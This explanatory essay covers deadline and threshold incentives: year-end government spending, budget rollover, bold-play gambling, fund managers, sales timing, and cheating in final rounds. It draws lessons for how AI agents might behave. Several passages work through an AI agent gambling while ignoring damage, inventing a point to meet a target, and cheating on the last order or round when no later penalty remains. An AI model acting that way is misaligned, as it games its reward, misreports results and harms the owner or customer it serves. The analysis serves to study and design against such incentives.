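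*Do governments go Christmas shopping?*, an article from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), reported no year-end spike in the United States. The contradiction with Liebman and Mahoney may come from what each analysis counted. They studied contracts, which make up about 15% of US federal spending. Benefits, interest and salaries make up more than three quarters and can hardly bunch at the end of the year. Liebman and Mahoney also dated spending by when an agency signed a contract, and the payments may follow much later.

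A careful agency might put off a useful but non-urgent renovation until it knows it won't need the money for an emergency. Spending would then rise in September without any fall in the quality of what the agency buys, so a spike doesn't prove waste.

### Did the late projects turn out worse?

Liebman and Mahoney measured quality using the I.T. Dashboard, a public website that tracks the federal government's major information technology projects. Their sample contained 686 projects with total planned spending of $130 billion. They counted a project as year-end if the agency signed the project's first contract in the last seven days of September.

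Each project has an overall rating from 0 to 10, based on three components. The first measures how far costs have departed from the plan, and the second measures how late the project is. For the third, the agency's chief information officer (CIO), who is responsible for its technology, evaluates the risk that the project will not achieve its goals. The overall rating is either the average of the three components or the CIO's evaluation, whichever is lower. A project that is on time and on budget can therefore score 2.5 if the CIO considers it risky enough.

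Projects from the last week of the fiscal year scored much worse. Of the money committed in that week, 48.7% went to projects rated below 4, compared with 8.6% during the rest of the year. By number of projects, the gap is smaller, at 10.6% against 5.7%. Only about ten year-end projects scored that badly, and a few very large ones account for much of the difference in dollars. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published article, overstates how common the failures were. It reports that 25.79% of last-week projects had the lowest ratings, but this appears to be a share of spending. The working paper's figure by number of projects is 8.5%.

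Liebman and Mahoney then controlled for other differences between projects. In the published version, year-end projects had at least 2.3 times the odds of a lower score. The working paper's range was 2.2 to 5.6, and its abstract described year-end projects as that many times "more likely" to score below the central value. But these are ratios of odds, and ratios of probabilities would be smaller. If 10% of ordinary spending fell below some score, 2.3 times the odds would put about 20% of year-end spending below it, and 5.6 times the odds would put about 38% below it.

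The working paper's estimate was 3.8 without controls. It fell to 2.2 when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects that began in the same year, and rose to 5.6 when they also controlled for the agency and the project's type and stage. With all these controls and every project weighted equally, it was about 1.8. The size of the effect is uncertain, but all the estimates imply lower ratings at the end of the year.

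The fall comes entirely from the CIOs' evaluations. Neither the cost score nor the schedule score differed significantly between year-end projects and the rest. Liebman and Mahoney argued that the CIOs' evaluations are more informative, because managers can reset a missed milestone and then appear to be on schedule. But a CIO who remembers that a project began in a September rush might mark it down for that reason alone. To test this, they compared CIOs who had been at their agency for more than three years with newer ones, who were less likely to remember. In the 2017 appendix, the fall was larger among the longer-serving CIOs, which is consistent with this bias. The two estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, however, so the bias remains possible but unconfirmed.

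The evaluations also measure a different kind of quality from the model's. The model predicts that agencies will buy things of little value, but a CIO rates how likely a project is to achieve its goals, so a well-run project that nobody needs can score 10. Low ratings are therefore better evidence of hurried planning than of pointless purchases.

*Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018) used the same website for the fiscal years 2014 to 2017 and found no fall in quality among projects that began in September. On the CIOs' five-point scale, those 57 projects averaged 4.11, and the 151 others averaged 3.90. The paper also found that competitive bidding for State and Energy department contracts was, if anything, slightly more common in September.

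This comparison is less careful than Liebman and Mahoney's because Fichtner and Albanese calculated simple correlations without controlling for agency or type of project. Looking at the whole of September could also hide a problem in its last week. The longer period can't fully explain the different result, though, because Liebman and Mahoney had also found lower ratings for September as a whole. They weighted that estimate by spending, while Fichtner and Albanese counted every project equally, so a few huge projects that did badly would lower the first estimate more than the second. Purchasing practice may also have improved. Both studies rely on CIO ratings, and Fichtner and Albanese pointed out that government auditors who reviewed 25 defence programmes in 2016 found that the ratings understated the risk in 19 of them.

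Year-end spending can also be assessed by the prices paid, which avoids relying on subjective ratings. In *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, Klymak and Baumann (2022) studied public tenders in Ukraine and found that firms bid significantly higher prices in the last month of the fiscal year. They used a neural network to infer suppliers' costs from their bidding behavior, and estimated that suppliers' margins on less competitive tenders were about 7.5% higher at the end of the year. At these higher prices, the buyer gets less for its money even if it needs everything it buys.

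The year-end spike in US contracts is well established. Quality probably falls too, but this is less certain because the best US evidence depends on one official's judgement of each project and on a few large failures.

### Why agencies wait

Late budgets explain a little of the rush. Congress never completed its yearly budget process on time between 2000 and 2009, so agencies often had less than a full year to spend their money. Liebman and Mahoney estimated that a ten-week delay, about the average, adds one percentage point to the last week's share of contract spending. Without the delay, the last week would still have about 8% of the year's spending, more than four times an even share.

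Seasonal need doesn't seem to be the cause either. Fiscal years end at different times in different countries, and Eichenauer's later version of *December Fever in Public Finance* used these differences to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the season. It covers 27 wealthy countries' contributions to World Bank funds from 2002 to 2013, and attributes the spikes to the end of the fiscal year. These contributions are a special case because the funds that receive them have no yearly deadline. A government that contributes in the last week of its fiscal year may therefore be saving the money rather than wasting it.

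Part of a year-end spending spike can come from bookkeeping. *Year-end purchases in Finnish municipalities* (2018) matched budgets with purchase records and found that municipalities with more unused money in early December recorded more spending that month and less in January and February. The drop was at least partly because they entered many purchases billed in January and February as December expenses. Some of the effect of the unused money was therefore on the dates in the accounts, not on what the municipalities bought.

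Another explanation is that contracting officials are overloaded in September. In the 2017 appendix, the share of spending on contracts that were open to competition but attracted only one bidder was 1.3 percentage points higher in the last week, from a base of about 20%. Contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, which often need extra approvals, were 3.1 percentage points less common. Both changes would be expected if officials were short of time, but Liebman and Mahoney concluded that their evidence could not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that agencies save their least valuable projects for last.

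An agency in late September can therefore have money left over but be short of staff time. The leftover money may even cause the shortage, since officials would be less busy if they had less to spend.

Procrastination would also produce a late rush. The least competent offices might be the ones that leave everything until September, which would make year-end projects worse even if the deadline had no effect on anyone's standards. Liebman and Mahoney tested this by comparing projects from the same contracting office. Year-end projects still scored 0.82 points lower when every project counted equally. They scored 0.66 points lower when weighted by spending, but that estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero.

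The other possibility is that everybody procrastinates, which comparing projects within an office can't rule out. In *Putting It Off for Later*, Baumann (2019) argued that procrastination fits British data better than saving for emergencies does. Finding good projects takes effort all year, but departments answer for their performance only once a year, so officials put the work off. According to an earlier version of the paper, capital spending in the final month was 1.91 times the monthly average in the United Kingdom and 3.06 times in Northern Ireland. Eichenauer reports that Baumann also objected to the American model because it requires agencies to be more than ten times as uncertain about their needs as professional forecasters are about figures such as unemployment. Baumann also found larger year-end spikes where spending needs were more certain, the opposite of what the model predicts.

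Eichenauer's own explanation for year-end spikes is poor planning. A department needs capable staff and good accounting software to spend exactly its budget by the end of the year, and departments without them find unexpected money in the last weeks. In the 2016 version, the spikes were substantially smaller in countries with more effective bureaucracies. The EBRD article noted a similar correlation. The 2016 version's tests of emergency saving and procrastination were inconclusive.

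Any of these reasons can leave an agency with unspent money in September, but the remedies differ. Better forecasts reduce the need for a reserve, for example, but don't make a procrastinating official start earlier.

### Letting agencies keep the money

The US Department of Justice is an exception to the usual rule. Since 1992 it has been able to move unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund that it can spend on information technology for up to five years. If expiring budgets cause the rush, the department should rush less on technology than on other purchases. The table shows the share of contract spending in the last week of the year.

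| | Information technology | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department's other purchases show the usual spike, so it does not appear to be simply better at planning. The share of its technology spending that falls in the last week is 9.5 percentage points lower, relative to other agencies and other purchases. This is some of the best evidence that expiring budgets cause late spending, although it comes from only one department.

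The evidence on quality is much weaker. The sample contained 15 technology projects from the Department of Justice, and only one began in the last week. That project had the highest rating of the 15, but one project is almost no evidence about whether rollover improves quality. Liebman and Mahoney found the difference from other agencies statistically significant but warned that it came from a single agency and few contracts.

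Their model shows why rollover should help. Suppose Congress tells the agency with $66.7 million left at the start of a second quiet half that it can carry unspent money into next year, when it will also receive its usual $100 million. Any money left at the end of next year would still expire. The agency would spend $33.3 million and carry over the rest, and its last dollar would buy something worth 75 cents instead of 37.5. If Congress kept half of whatever the agency saved, the agency would save only $13.3 million, and its last dollar would buy something worth about 47 cents.

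If an agency expects Congress to cut next year's budget by the amount it carries over, it gains nothing by saving and spends everything now. Liebman and Mahoney proved that Congress gets no benefit from allowing rollover if it cannot commit in advance to leaving that budget alone.

This may be why rollover has had mixed results. Eichenauer notes that letting British departments carry money forward did little to shrink their year-end spending spikes. The departments may have expected the Treasury to take the money back later, but procrastination would explain the result equally well. Eichenauer also cites research finding that Swedish municipalities ran larger surpluses where local managers could carry money over and were more likely to be dismissed for running a deficit.

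To estimate the possible gain from rollover, Liebman and Mahoney extended the model to monthly spending over an endless series of years. They adjusted its two main parameters until it matched the size of the September spike and the fall in ratings for projects that began that month, then simulated full rollover. In the 2017 appendix, the gain equaled 13.4% of government spending without rollover, or 16.0% with a different formula for diminishing returns, which means Congress could cut the agency's budget by about that much and still get the same value from it.

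Letting agencies use last year's money for one extra month gave 41% of the full gain, and four extra months gave 90%. The rush doesn't just move to the new deadline, because the agency already has its new budget during the extension. It can keep that budget for emergencies and spend the old money first, on ordinary needs.

These estimates depend on the strong assumptions that Congress never cuts a later budget because an agency saved, that officials do not procrastinate, and that agencies have no informal ways of saving, such as placing money in contracts that they can later use for something else. The simulation also treats the dashboard ratings as a measure of value per dollar, although the CIOs were judging risk. If the low ratings reflect overworked staff, rollover would still help by spreading the work over more months, but the model would have the wrong mechanism and the 13% estimate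 could be far off.

Some proposals are more modest. In *December fever rages*, Christl and Köppl-Turyna (2017) reported that the Austrian government pays out about 17% more in December than in an average month, and suggested letting agencies set aside up to 3% of their allocations to use as they see fit. *Reducing “Dezemberfieber”*, a review named after the German term for the year-end rush, recommends that Germany allow part of unspent budgets to roll over, with the rest going to underfunded divisions. Baumann proposed a charge on spending, at a rate that varies over the year, which would discourage late purchases even by officials who simply procrastinate.

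### What carries over to AI agents

The model is the part of this research that applies most directly to AI agents, because it assumes nothing specific to people. It also implies that a test has to include uncertainty about later needs. An agent that knows from the start everything it will need has no reason to build up a reserve, so a test with a fixed list of purchases could miss the effect completely.

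The fear of future cuts carries over less easily to AI agents. Officials often worry that Congress will treat returned money as a sign that they need less, although Eichenauer found no evidence that this fear is justified. The fear would explain behaviour that the basic model does not. Fichtner and Albanese quote a US senator, Rand Paul, who had heard of military aircraft hovering at the end of runways to burn off fuel. Doing this makes sense only if leftover fuel has a negative terminal value, meaning that it harms the agency rather than merely being worthless to it.

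An AI agent whose objective stops at the end of the episode has no reason to spend leftover money to protect its next budget. Its developers could give it one by basing each budget on what the agent spent in the previous episode and rewarding it for its results across many episodes. A company might set its purchasing agent's budget this way just to save money, but it would be copying the feature of public budgeting that officials most often blame for waste. Without that feature, an AI agent should be more willing than a public agency to leave money unspent when nothing it could buy has any value.

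Contracting staff can run short of time at the end of the fiscal year. Similarly, an AI agent that leaves most of its purchases until the last few steps may run short of steps and skip the price comparisons it made for earlier purchases.

Eichenauer's finding about effective bureaucracies complicates the idea that distortions near a deadline grow with competence. A more capable agent is better at finding a use for money that is about to expire, but it may also forecast its needs better and have less left over. The year-end spending spike could therefore shrink as agents improve, even if they become more willing to spend whatever remains. To separate these two effects, a tester would need to give weak and strong agents the same surplus shortly before the deadline, instead of letting each keep whatever it had left.

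If the higher prices in Ukraine came from firms that knew their customers had to spend, sellers that know when an AI agent's budget expires could also raise their prices. The agent might then overpay even for things it needs. Restricting it to useful purchases would not prevent this, but hiding the deadline from sellers might.

The size of the year-end spike in government spending is a poor guide to what AI agents will do. The 4.9-fold increase reflects American procurement law, late budgets and the habits that thousands of officials have formed over many fiscal years. A language model given an expiring budget for the first time lacks that experience.

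Developers can also reward saving more reliably than Congress, which can't easily stop a later Congress from taking saved money back. If a developer gives leftover money a terminal value during training, the agent doesn't have to trust a promise, because it receives that reward in every episode. Trust does matter when someone only tells a language model that unspent money will carry over. If the model doesn't believe this, it may spend the money anyway, like an agency that expects a cut.

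## Targets, quotas and scores that reset

Scores can expire like budgets. A salesperson's count of sales typically resets to zero each quarter, and a bonus may depend on reaching a quota before then. A salesperson who is two sales short on the last day has too little time, whereas a government agency with money left in September has a surplus that is about to expire. The salesperson's shortage is risky for the employer because the bonus is all-or-nothing, so finishing two sales short earns no more than finishing twenty short.

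### Three points by the deadline

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it has at least 3 points when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise. At each step it can take a safe action, which adds 1 point, or a risky one, which adds 3 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise causes damage that doesn't affect the score. The agent is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it maximises its average reward regardless of how much the reward varies. Since the reward is either 1 or 0, its average is the probability of reaching the target.

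With three steps left and no points, the agent is certain to succeed if it plays safe three times. If a failed tool call wastes the first step, two safe actions would bring it to only 2 points, which earn nothing. Gambling twice succeeds unless both gambles fail, so the chance of success is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. The table shows the best action in each position and the probability of reaching the target.

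| Points so far | Three steps left | Two steps left | One step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe, 1 | Risky, 0.51 | Risky, 0.3 |
| 1 | Either, 1 | Safe, 1 | Risky, 0.3 |
| 2 | Either, 1 | Either, 1 | Safe, 1 |

If the agent were rewarded for each point, the safe action would always be better, because it adds 1 point and the risky one adds 0.9 on average. The agent's owner would then get 2 points from the last two steps. Under the threshold reward, an agent that gambles until it succeeds brings in an average of 1.53 points and causes damage an average of 1.19 times.

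Once the agent has 3 points, it gains nothing by earning more, so it should stop if acting takes any effort or money. An agent that is ahead may still take risks. With 2 points and two steps left, it can gamble first and still reach the target with a safe action afterwards. Because the score ignores the damage from gambling, the agent has no reason to prefer two safe steps.

An agent that is ahead has a reason to be cautious if a failed gamble can cost it points. Suppose its final score follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the target is $T$. Its chance of success is

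$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An agent that expects to finish 10 points short has a 2% chance of success if $\sigma$ is 5 and a 31% chance if $\sigma$ is 20. It should choose the wider spread even if that lowers its average by another 5 points, since its chance would still be 23%. An agent that expects to finish 10 points above the target should do the opposite, because the wider spread would cut its chance from 98% to 69%.

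### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in their theory of gambling, which Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, extended. A gambler has a fraction $f$ of the money they need and may stake any part of it. They win an amount equal to the stake with probability $w$ and lose the stake otherwise. If $w$ is below one half, the strategy with the best chance of reaching the goal is to stake

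$$\min(f,\, 1-f)$$

every time. In other words, the gambler bets everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Dubins and Savage called this *bold play*.

Suppose a gambler has $25, needs $100 and wins 40% of even-money bets. Bold play means staking $25 and then $50, which succeeds 16% of the time, when both bets win. Staking $5 at a time succeeds only 0.2% of the time. Each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, and a gambler who makes many small bets loses more because they stake far more in total.

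The result holds only if reaching the goal is all that counts, every bet is unfavourable and the gambler can stake as much as they have. If the odds are favourable and there is no deadline, small bets are best. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) gives the example of a gambler who has $100, needs $200 and wins 60% of bets. Staking everything at once gives a 60% chance of success. Staking about a tenth of the money each time raises the chance to 99.99% but takes 45 rounds on average, compared with 500 when staking $1 at a time.

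A deadline can make this patient gambler bold. If $f(i,T)$ is the best chance of success with $i$ dollars and $T$ rounds left, and $p$ is the chance of winning a bet, then

$$f(i,T) = \max_x \left\{ p\,f(i+x,\,T-1) + (1-p)\,f(i-x,\,T-1) \right\}$$

where $x$ is the stake. With three rounds left, the gambler should stake $50, which gives a 64.8% chance of success. With two rounds left or one, they should stake the whole $100. The odds of each bet haven't changed, but there is no longer time to recover from a loss.

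A deadline doesn't usually change the best strategy for unfavourable bets. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves that bold play remains best with limited playing time, as long as the gambler wins no more than half of the bets and a win pays no more than the stake.

Limiting the stakes changes the best strategy slightly. Suppose the gambler has $49, needs $100 and may stake at most $30. After staking $30 and losing, they would have $19, and three wins would take them to $38, $68 and $98, just short of the goal. After staking $29 and losing, they would have $20, and three wins would be enough. If the odds are poor enough, this makes $29 the better first bet. Schweinsberg proved that always staking as much as possible is not optimal for a large class of limits, however close $w$ is to one half. But the gambler in this example still bets more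 than half of their money. Capping the size of an agent's actions may therefore limit the damage from each one without removing the reason to gamble.

Unlike Dubins and Savage's gambler, the agent that needs 3 points can make progress safely. It takes bad bets only when it no longer has time to get the points that way.

### Fund managers who fall behind

Investors tend to move money into the mutual funds that performed best over the calendar year, and managers generally earn more when they manage more money. A manager who is behind in June might therefore take more risk to try to finish near the top. Brown, Harlow and Starks tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using data on 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. They found that funds with poor results at mid-year increased their volatility (how much their returns fluctuate) more than the mid-year winners did.

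Later studies challenged this result. Brown and colleagues used monthly returns, which give only about six observations for each half of the year. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) used daily returns, and the effect disappeared. Busse attributed the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates, caused by correlation between a fund's returns on nearby days.

Comparing losers with winners also can't show which group changed its behaviour. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) analysed 58,419 yearly records of funds from 1999 to 2022, again with daily returns. Compared with funds in the middle, the top fifth at mid-year cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points in the second half, and the bottom fifth cut theirs by 0.34 points. The trailing funds' risk rose slightly relative to the leaders' only because the leaders cut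 back further.

The leaders' behaviour fits a threshold reward better. Chen and colleagues showed mathematically that when several funds compete for a single prize, the leader should reduce its risk only if its lead is large enough, because with many rivals there is a good chance that one gets lucky. In the data, the funds with the largest leads did cut risk the most. The cut by the top fifth also grew to 0.82 points when the researchers ranked the funds at the start of December, which left rivals less time to catch up. These changes are small for funds with an average volatility of 20%.

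Under the same theory, trailing funds should take as much risk as they can, but they didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who are far behind may hold back because they fear losing their jobs. An AI agent has no job to lose, so it would lack this reason for restraint unless its objective included something similar.

The evidence for gambling is stronger where researchers looked at managers' own contracts. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, studied 3,265 US funds between 2000 and 2013. Many managers earn a bonus if their fund beats a stated benchmark, such as a share index, and pay no penalty if it doesn't. Extra risk is most valuable to them when the fund is close to the benchmark, because a small change in return can decide the bonus. Managers in that position at mid-year increased their risk the most. Managers without performance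 pay did not show this pattern, and the effect disappeared when the researchers assigned each fund a benchmark at random. The researchers estimated the cost to investors at about $26 billion a year.

Hedge fund managers usually face a threshold called a high-water mark, the highest value at which the fund has already paid a performance fee. The manager typically keeps 20% of any gain above the mark and earns no performance fee below it. In *Bad Bets*, de Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef (2013) followed 3,845 hedge funds from 1994 to 2006. To separate the effect of the threshold from that of poor management, they used market downturns, which pushed some types of fund further below the mark than others.

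Funds below their mark were 15% below it on average. A fund that far below took 50% more risk and earned 2.3 percentage points less. The researchers attributed about four fifths of the lower return to the risks themselves and the rest to reduced effort. The managers were thus accepting worse bets in exchange for a wider spread of outcomes, as the bell-curve example predicts. The published version, *Bad bets* (2023), again concluded that excessive risk often explains poor performance in the industry.

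Managers very far below the mark took less risk than those moderately below it. According to the 2013 paper, this is because risk lowers their returns just as much but is much less likely to earn them a fee. The agent in the 3-point example would not take less risk when far behind, because it loses nothing when a gamble fails.

A high-water mark doesn't reset each year, so a fund that is 15% below its mark at the end of December is still 15% below it at the start of January. Carrying the deficit forward isn't enough to prevent gambling, because the manager's performance fee still depends on getting above the mark.

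Hedge funds that are ahead at mid-year seem to take more risk rather than protect their leads. *The Relationship Between Hedge Fund Manager Compensation and Risk-Taking* (2024) summarises a study by Spencer Andrews and Salil Gadgil of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Using confidential regulatory filings, they found that both the worst and the best performers at mid-year became more volatile in the second half. The worst borrowed more and changed the types of assets they held. Managers of the best may have felt less need for caution because those above the mark keep earning a share of every further gain, whereas the winner of a tournament gains little from a wider margin.

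Together, these studies give good evidence that people take bad risks just below an explicit pay threshold, but only weak evidence that a low ranking alone makes them gamble.

### Moving sales between periods

A score that resets can also change when a result occurs. Suppose a salesperson earns a bonus for every quarter with at least 10 sales, and is on course for 9 sales this quarter and 11 the next. Bringing one sale forward earns two bonuses instead of one. If the quarters were reversed, delaying one sale would have the same effect. In both cases, the company still makes 20 sales but pays an extra bonus.

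Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, calls it forward selling when salespeople pull sales into the current quarter, and delayed selling when they hold sales back for the next. A sale beyond the quota adds nothing to this quarter's bonus, but if delayed it may count towards the next one. Delaying therefore makes sense only for a salesperson who cares about the next quarter. An AI agent has a reason to pull results forward, but none to hold them back unless its objective also covers later episodes.

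Salespeople often have to offer customers an incentive to change when they buy, and the employer pays for it. Suppose a company pays a commission of 2% on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. Two deals of $500,000 earn the salesperson $20,000 if they close in different quarters and $60,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson could offer the second customer a 20% discount to sign early and still earn $50,000. The company would lose $100,000 in revenue and pay $30,000 more in commission than if the second customer had signed the next quarter at full price.

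Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a large business software company whose commission rates rose with sales. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, averaging about $350,000 each. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it one quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. The mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

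A reader with 25 years in the industry disagreed with Kwak, saying that salespeople can rarely grant such discounts themselves and that the main cause is executives chasing quarterly results. But pressure from executives would presumably affect everyone at the end of a quarter, so it doesn't easily explain why the discounts depended on each salesperson's own commission. Managers with their own targets may, however, have approved the discounts more readily.

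Managers' targets can distort other decisions too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, examined records from 244 companies and found that sales managers close to their own quotas were more likely to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson attributed 13% to 15% of such decisions to the managers' interest in reaching their targets. Keeping a weak salesperson presumably brings in more sales before the deadline than leaving the post empty, but the company bears the cost of employing that person for longer.

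It is less clear how much of a year-end rush is shifted from the next year. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers' sales rose at the end of their fiscal years and fell at the beginning, on top of the ordinary seasonal pattern. For example, computer sales rose 5.3% and fell 6.4%, while office machine sales rose 4.3% and fell 4.4%. The similar sizes of the rises and falls suggest that salespeople were mainly moving sales from one fiscal year to another, but Oyer couldn't see their contracts.

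Steenburgh's study covered 2,570 salespeople at an office equipment company from 1999 to 2001. Steenburgh could see their contract, which paid commission on every sale plus bonuses for meeting quarterly and yearly quotas. To account for customers' buying habits, Steenburgh used sales by independent dealers, who had no reason to concentrate their sales at the end of a quarter.

Looking only at the end of the year, Steenburgh found that revenue rose by about 20% in December and fell by 29% in January, which resembled Oyer's pattern. But sales also rose at the end of every other quarter, which had inflated the estimate of a normal month. After Steenburgh accounted for the quarterly bonuses, the December rise was 77% and the January fall was 31%. The fall offset only 41% of the rise, and Steenburgh concluded that the bonuses mainly made people work harder.

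These totals can hide some shifting. If one salesperson brings a January sale forward to December while another delays a December sale until January, the monthly totals don't change. Some of the January fall could also come from tired people working less. To measure shifting in AI agents, a tester would need to follow individual tasks across the reset, not just compare total scores before and after it.

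A threshold can influence people even if no money depends on it. In *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, Larkin studied a yearly award for the top 10% of salespeople at a software company. Winners got a congratulatory email from the chief executive and a gold star on their business cards, but no cash. Larkin estimated that the award was worth $30,000 to salespeople, based on the commission they gave up to win it.

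### Misreporting

Just below a threshold, a small lie can earn the full reward. An agent with 2 points at the end of the 3-point task could raise its reward from 0 to 1 by inventing one point. With no points, it would have to invent 3, and with 3 already, it would gain nothing by lying. If each point earned a reward instead, every false point would be worth the same amount, so the agent would have less reason to lie just below the target but some reason to lie at every other score.

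A reset can make the gain from a false point permanent. An auditor who later finds the point can subtract it from a running total, but if the score has already returned to zero, there may be nothing left to correct.

*How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) draws on interviews in several industries and reports that some salespeople falsified data and invented customers. Interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are or whether they increase before a deadline. Steenburgh also cites research showing that managers adjusted accruals in response to their bonus contracts. Accruals are accounting entries that assign income and costs to a period regardless of when the cash moves, so adjusting them can change reported profit without changing what the company sold.

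An unusual number of results just above a target is a warning sign, but honest effort can produce the same pattern. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu found that the daily sales of small retail teams bunched at the level that earned a bonus. Sales also bunched at levels where the commission rate rose, even though further sales paid more. The teams seem to have treated these levels as goals and eased off after reaching them. Detecting false reports therefore requires an independent count of the results, but that count would not detect gambling or shifted sales, because those results are real.

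### What smoother payoffs can and cannot fix

A reward for every point removes the reason to gamble in the 3-point example, but even a small bonus for reaching the target can restore it. On the last step, an agent that needs 2 or 3 more points gets 1 point from the safe action. The risky action gives it 0.9 points on average plus a 0.3 chance of the bonus, so it should gamble if the bonus is worth more than a third of a point.

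Partial credit can also stop the gambling. Suppose each point earns a third of the reward, up to a maximum of 3 points. With two steps left and no points, playing safe earns 0.67 of the reward, while any plan that includes a gamble earns at most 0.53 on average. But the agent still has no reason to continue after its third point. Without the maximum, it would continue, just as a salesperson on a flat commission has as much reason to make the eleventh sale as the tenth.

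Smoothing works in this example because the gamble earns fewer points on average than the safe action. If the gamble's chance of success were 0.4 instead of 0.3, it would average 1.2 points, and an agent rewarded for each point would gamble at every step. To prevent that, the designer would have to include the damage in the score. With the original odds and threshold reward, a penalty of more than 3/7 for each failed gamble would also remove the incentive to gamble.

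Steenburgh's results suggest that smoother pay may reduce people's effort. Developers of AI agents have less reason to worry about this, but targets still have advantages. A target is often easier to check than a graded score, and it sometimes reflects what the owner needs. If three pumps will keep a building dry and two won't, a 51% chance of getting three is better than getting two for certain. Gambling is then correct, provided the objective counts the damage from failure.

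A smooth payoff does not give leftover resources any value. The purchasing agent that bought unneeded printer paper had no target to reach, so smoothing its reward would not have stopped it, but assigning a terminal value to unspent money would have.

But giving leftover money a terminal value does not prevent gambling. Suppose every unspent dollar counts in full, but completing the shopping list earns a bonus worth $500 to the agent. The agent should then spend its last $300 on any offer with more than a 60% chance of completing the list, even if the missing item is worth only $90 to the company.

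## Cheating when no future penalty remains

An agent that invents a sale to reach its quota may lose its owner's trust if someone finds the false entry. Like other consequences that come after the episode, lost trust can't deter the agent on the last step. How long before the last step the agent starts to cheat depends on how likely it is to be caught.

Suppose a supplier's agent fills a series of orders for one customer. It earns 3 for an honest order and 5 if it sends inferior goods. If the customer notices, they buy only the cheapest items from then on, and each later order earns the agent 1. When the customer always notices, the agent earns the most by staying honest until the last order and cheating on that one. With two orders left, cheating on the first earns 5 + 1 = 6, while waiting until the last earns 3 + 5 = 8.

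If the customer notices cheating only a quarter of the time, the agent earns the most by starting to cheat when three orders are left. Cheating on all three earns 12.25 on average, slightly more than the 12 from filling one honestly and cheating on the other two. With four orders left, the agent does better to fill the next one honestly. Weaker monitoring therefore lengthens the period of cheating at the end.

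Some penalties work just as well on the last step. Suppose the customer also fined the agent as soon as they noticed the cheating. Any fine above 8 points would make cheating unprofitable on the last order too, because the agent would lose the points before the episode ended.

### How cooperation unravels

In this example only the supplier's agent can cheat. When both sides can cheat and both know when their dealings will end, the last step can affect every step before it. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore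 earns a player more in that round, whatever the other player does.

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round 10 nobody can retaliate later, so both defect. In round 9 each player expects the other to defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating would bring no later benefit and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who reason this way earn 10 points each instead of the 30 they would earn by cooperating throughout.

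*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a formal proof for a game in which a player can give up $c$ to help another. If everyone will refuse to help after step $t$ regardless of what has happened, then helping at step $t$ can't change anything later, so the player is only choosing between losing $c$ by helping and losing nothing by refusing.

The argument needs more assumptions the further back it goes. Defecting in round 10 is best for anyone who wants points, whatever they believe about the other player. Defecting in round 9 is best only if the other player's choice in round 10 doesn't depend on it. For the argument to reach round 1, each player must believe that the other reasons the same way about every later round. So a player who knows which round is last can defect in that round and still cooperate in the earlier ones.

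### Why people keep cooperating

In experiments, cooperation rarely unravels completely. According to *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), people cooperate more at the start of longer games, and less as a game progresses. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) analysed earlier experiments, ran a new one, and found that the details of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start. Backward induction predicts no cooperation, regardless of those details.

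Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that players may cooperate because they have incomplete information about each other's options, motivation or behaviour.

A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability $p$ that their partner will cooperate until someone defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Otherwise, the partner always defects. With $n$ rounds left, the player could defect throughout. Alternatively, they could cooperate once to find out which kind of partner they have, and if the partner also cooperates, continue until the last round and then defect. Compared with defecting throughout, this gains $2(n-1)$ points against the cooperative partner and loses 1 point against the other. It is the better plan when

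$$p > \frac{1}{2n-1}$$

With ten rounds left, a chance of just over 5% that the partner isn't fully rational is enough to sustain cooperation, but with two rounds left it has to be more than a third. A little doubt can therefore sustain cooperation early in a game but not near its end, which resembles what people do. *Evolutionary games on graphs* similarly states that either the game must be long enough or the chance of a partner who isn't fully rational must be high enough.

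The same work suggests that people may treat a short laboratory game as part of their everyday lives, where reputation matters. A reinforcement learning agent that trains in separate episodes normally has no reputation to protect outside the current episode.

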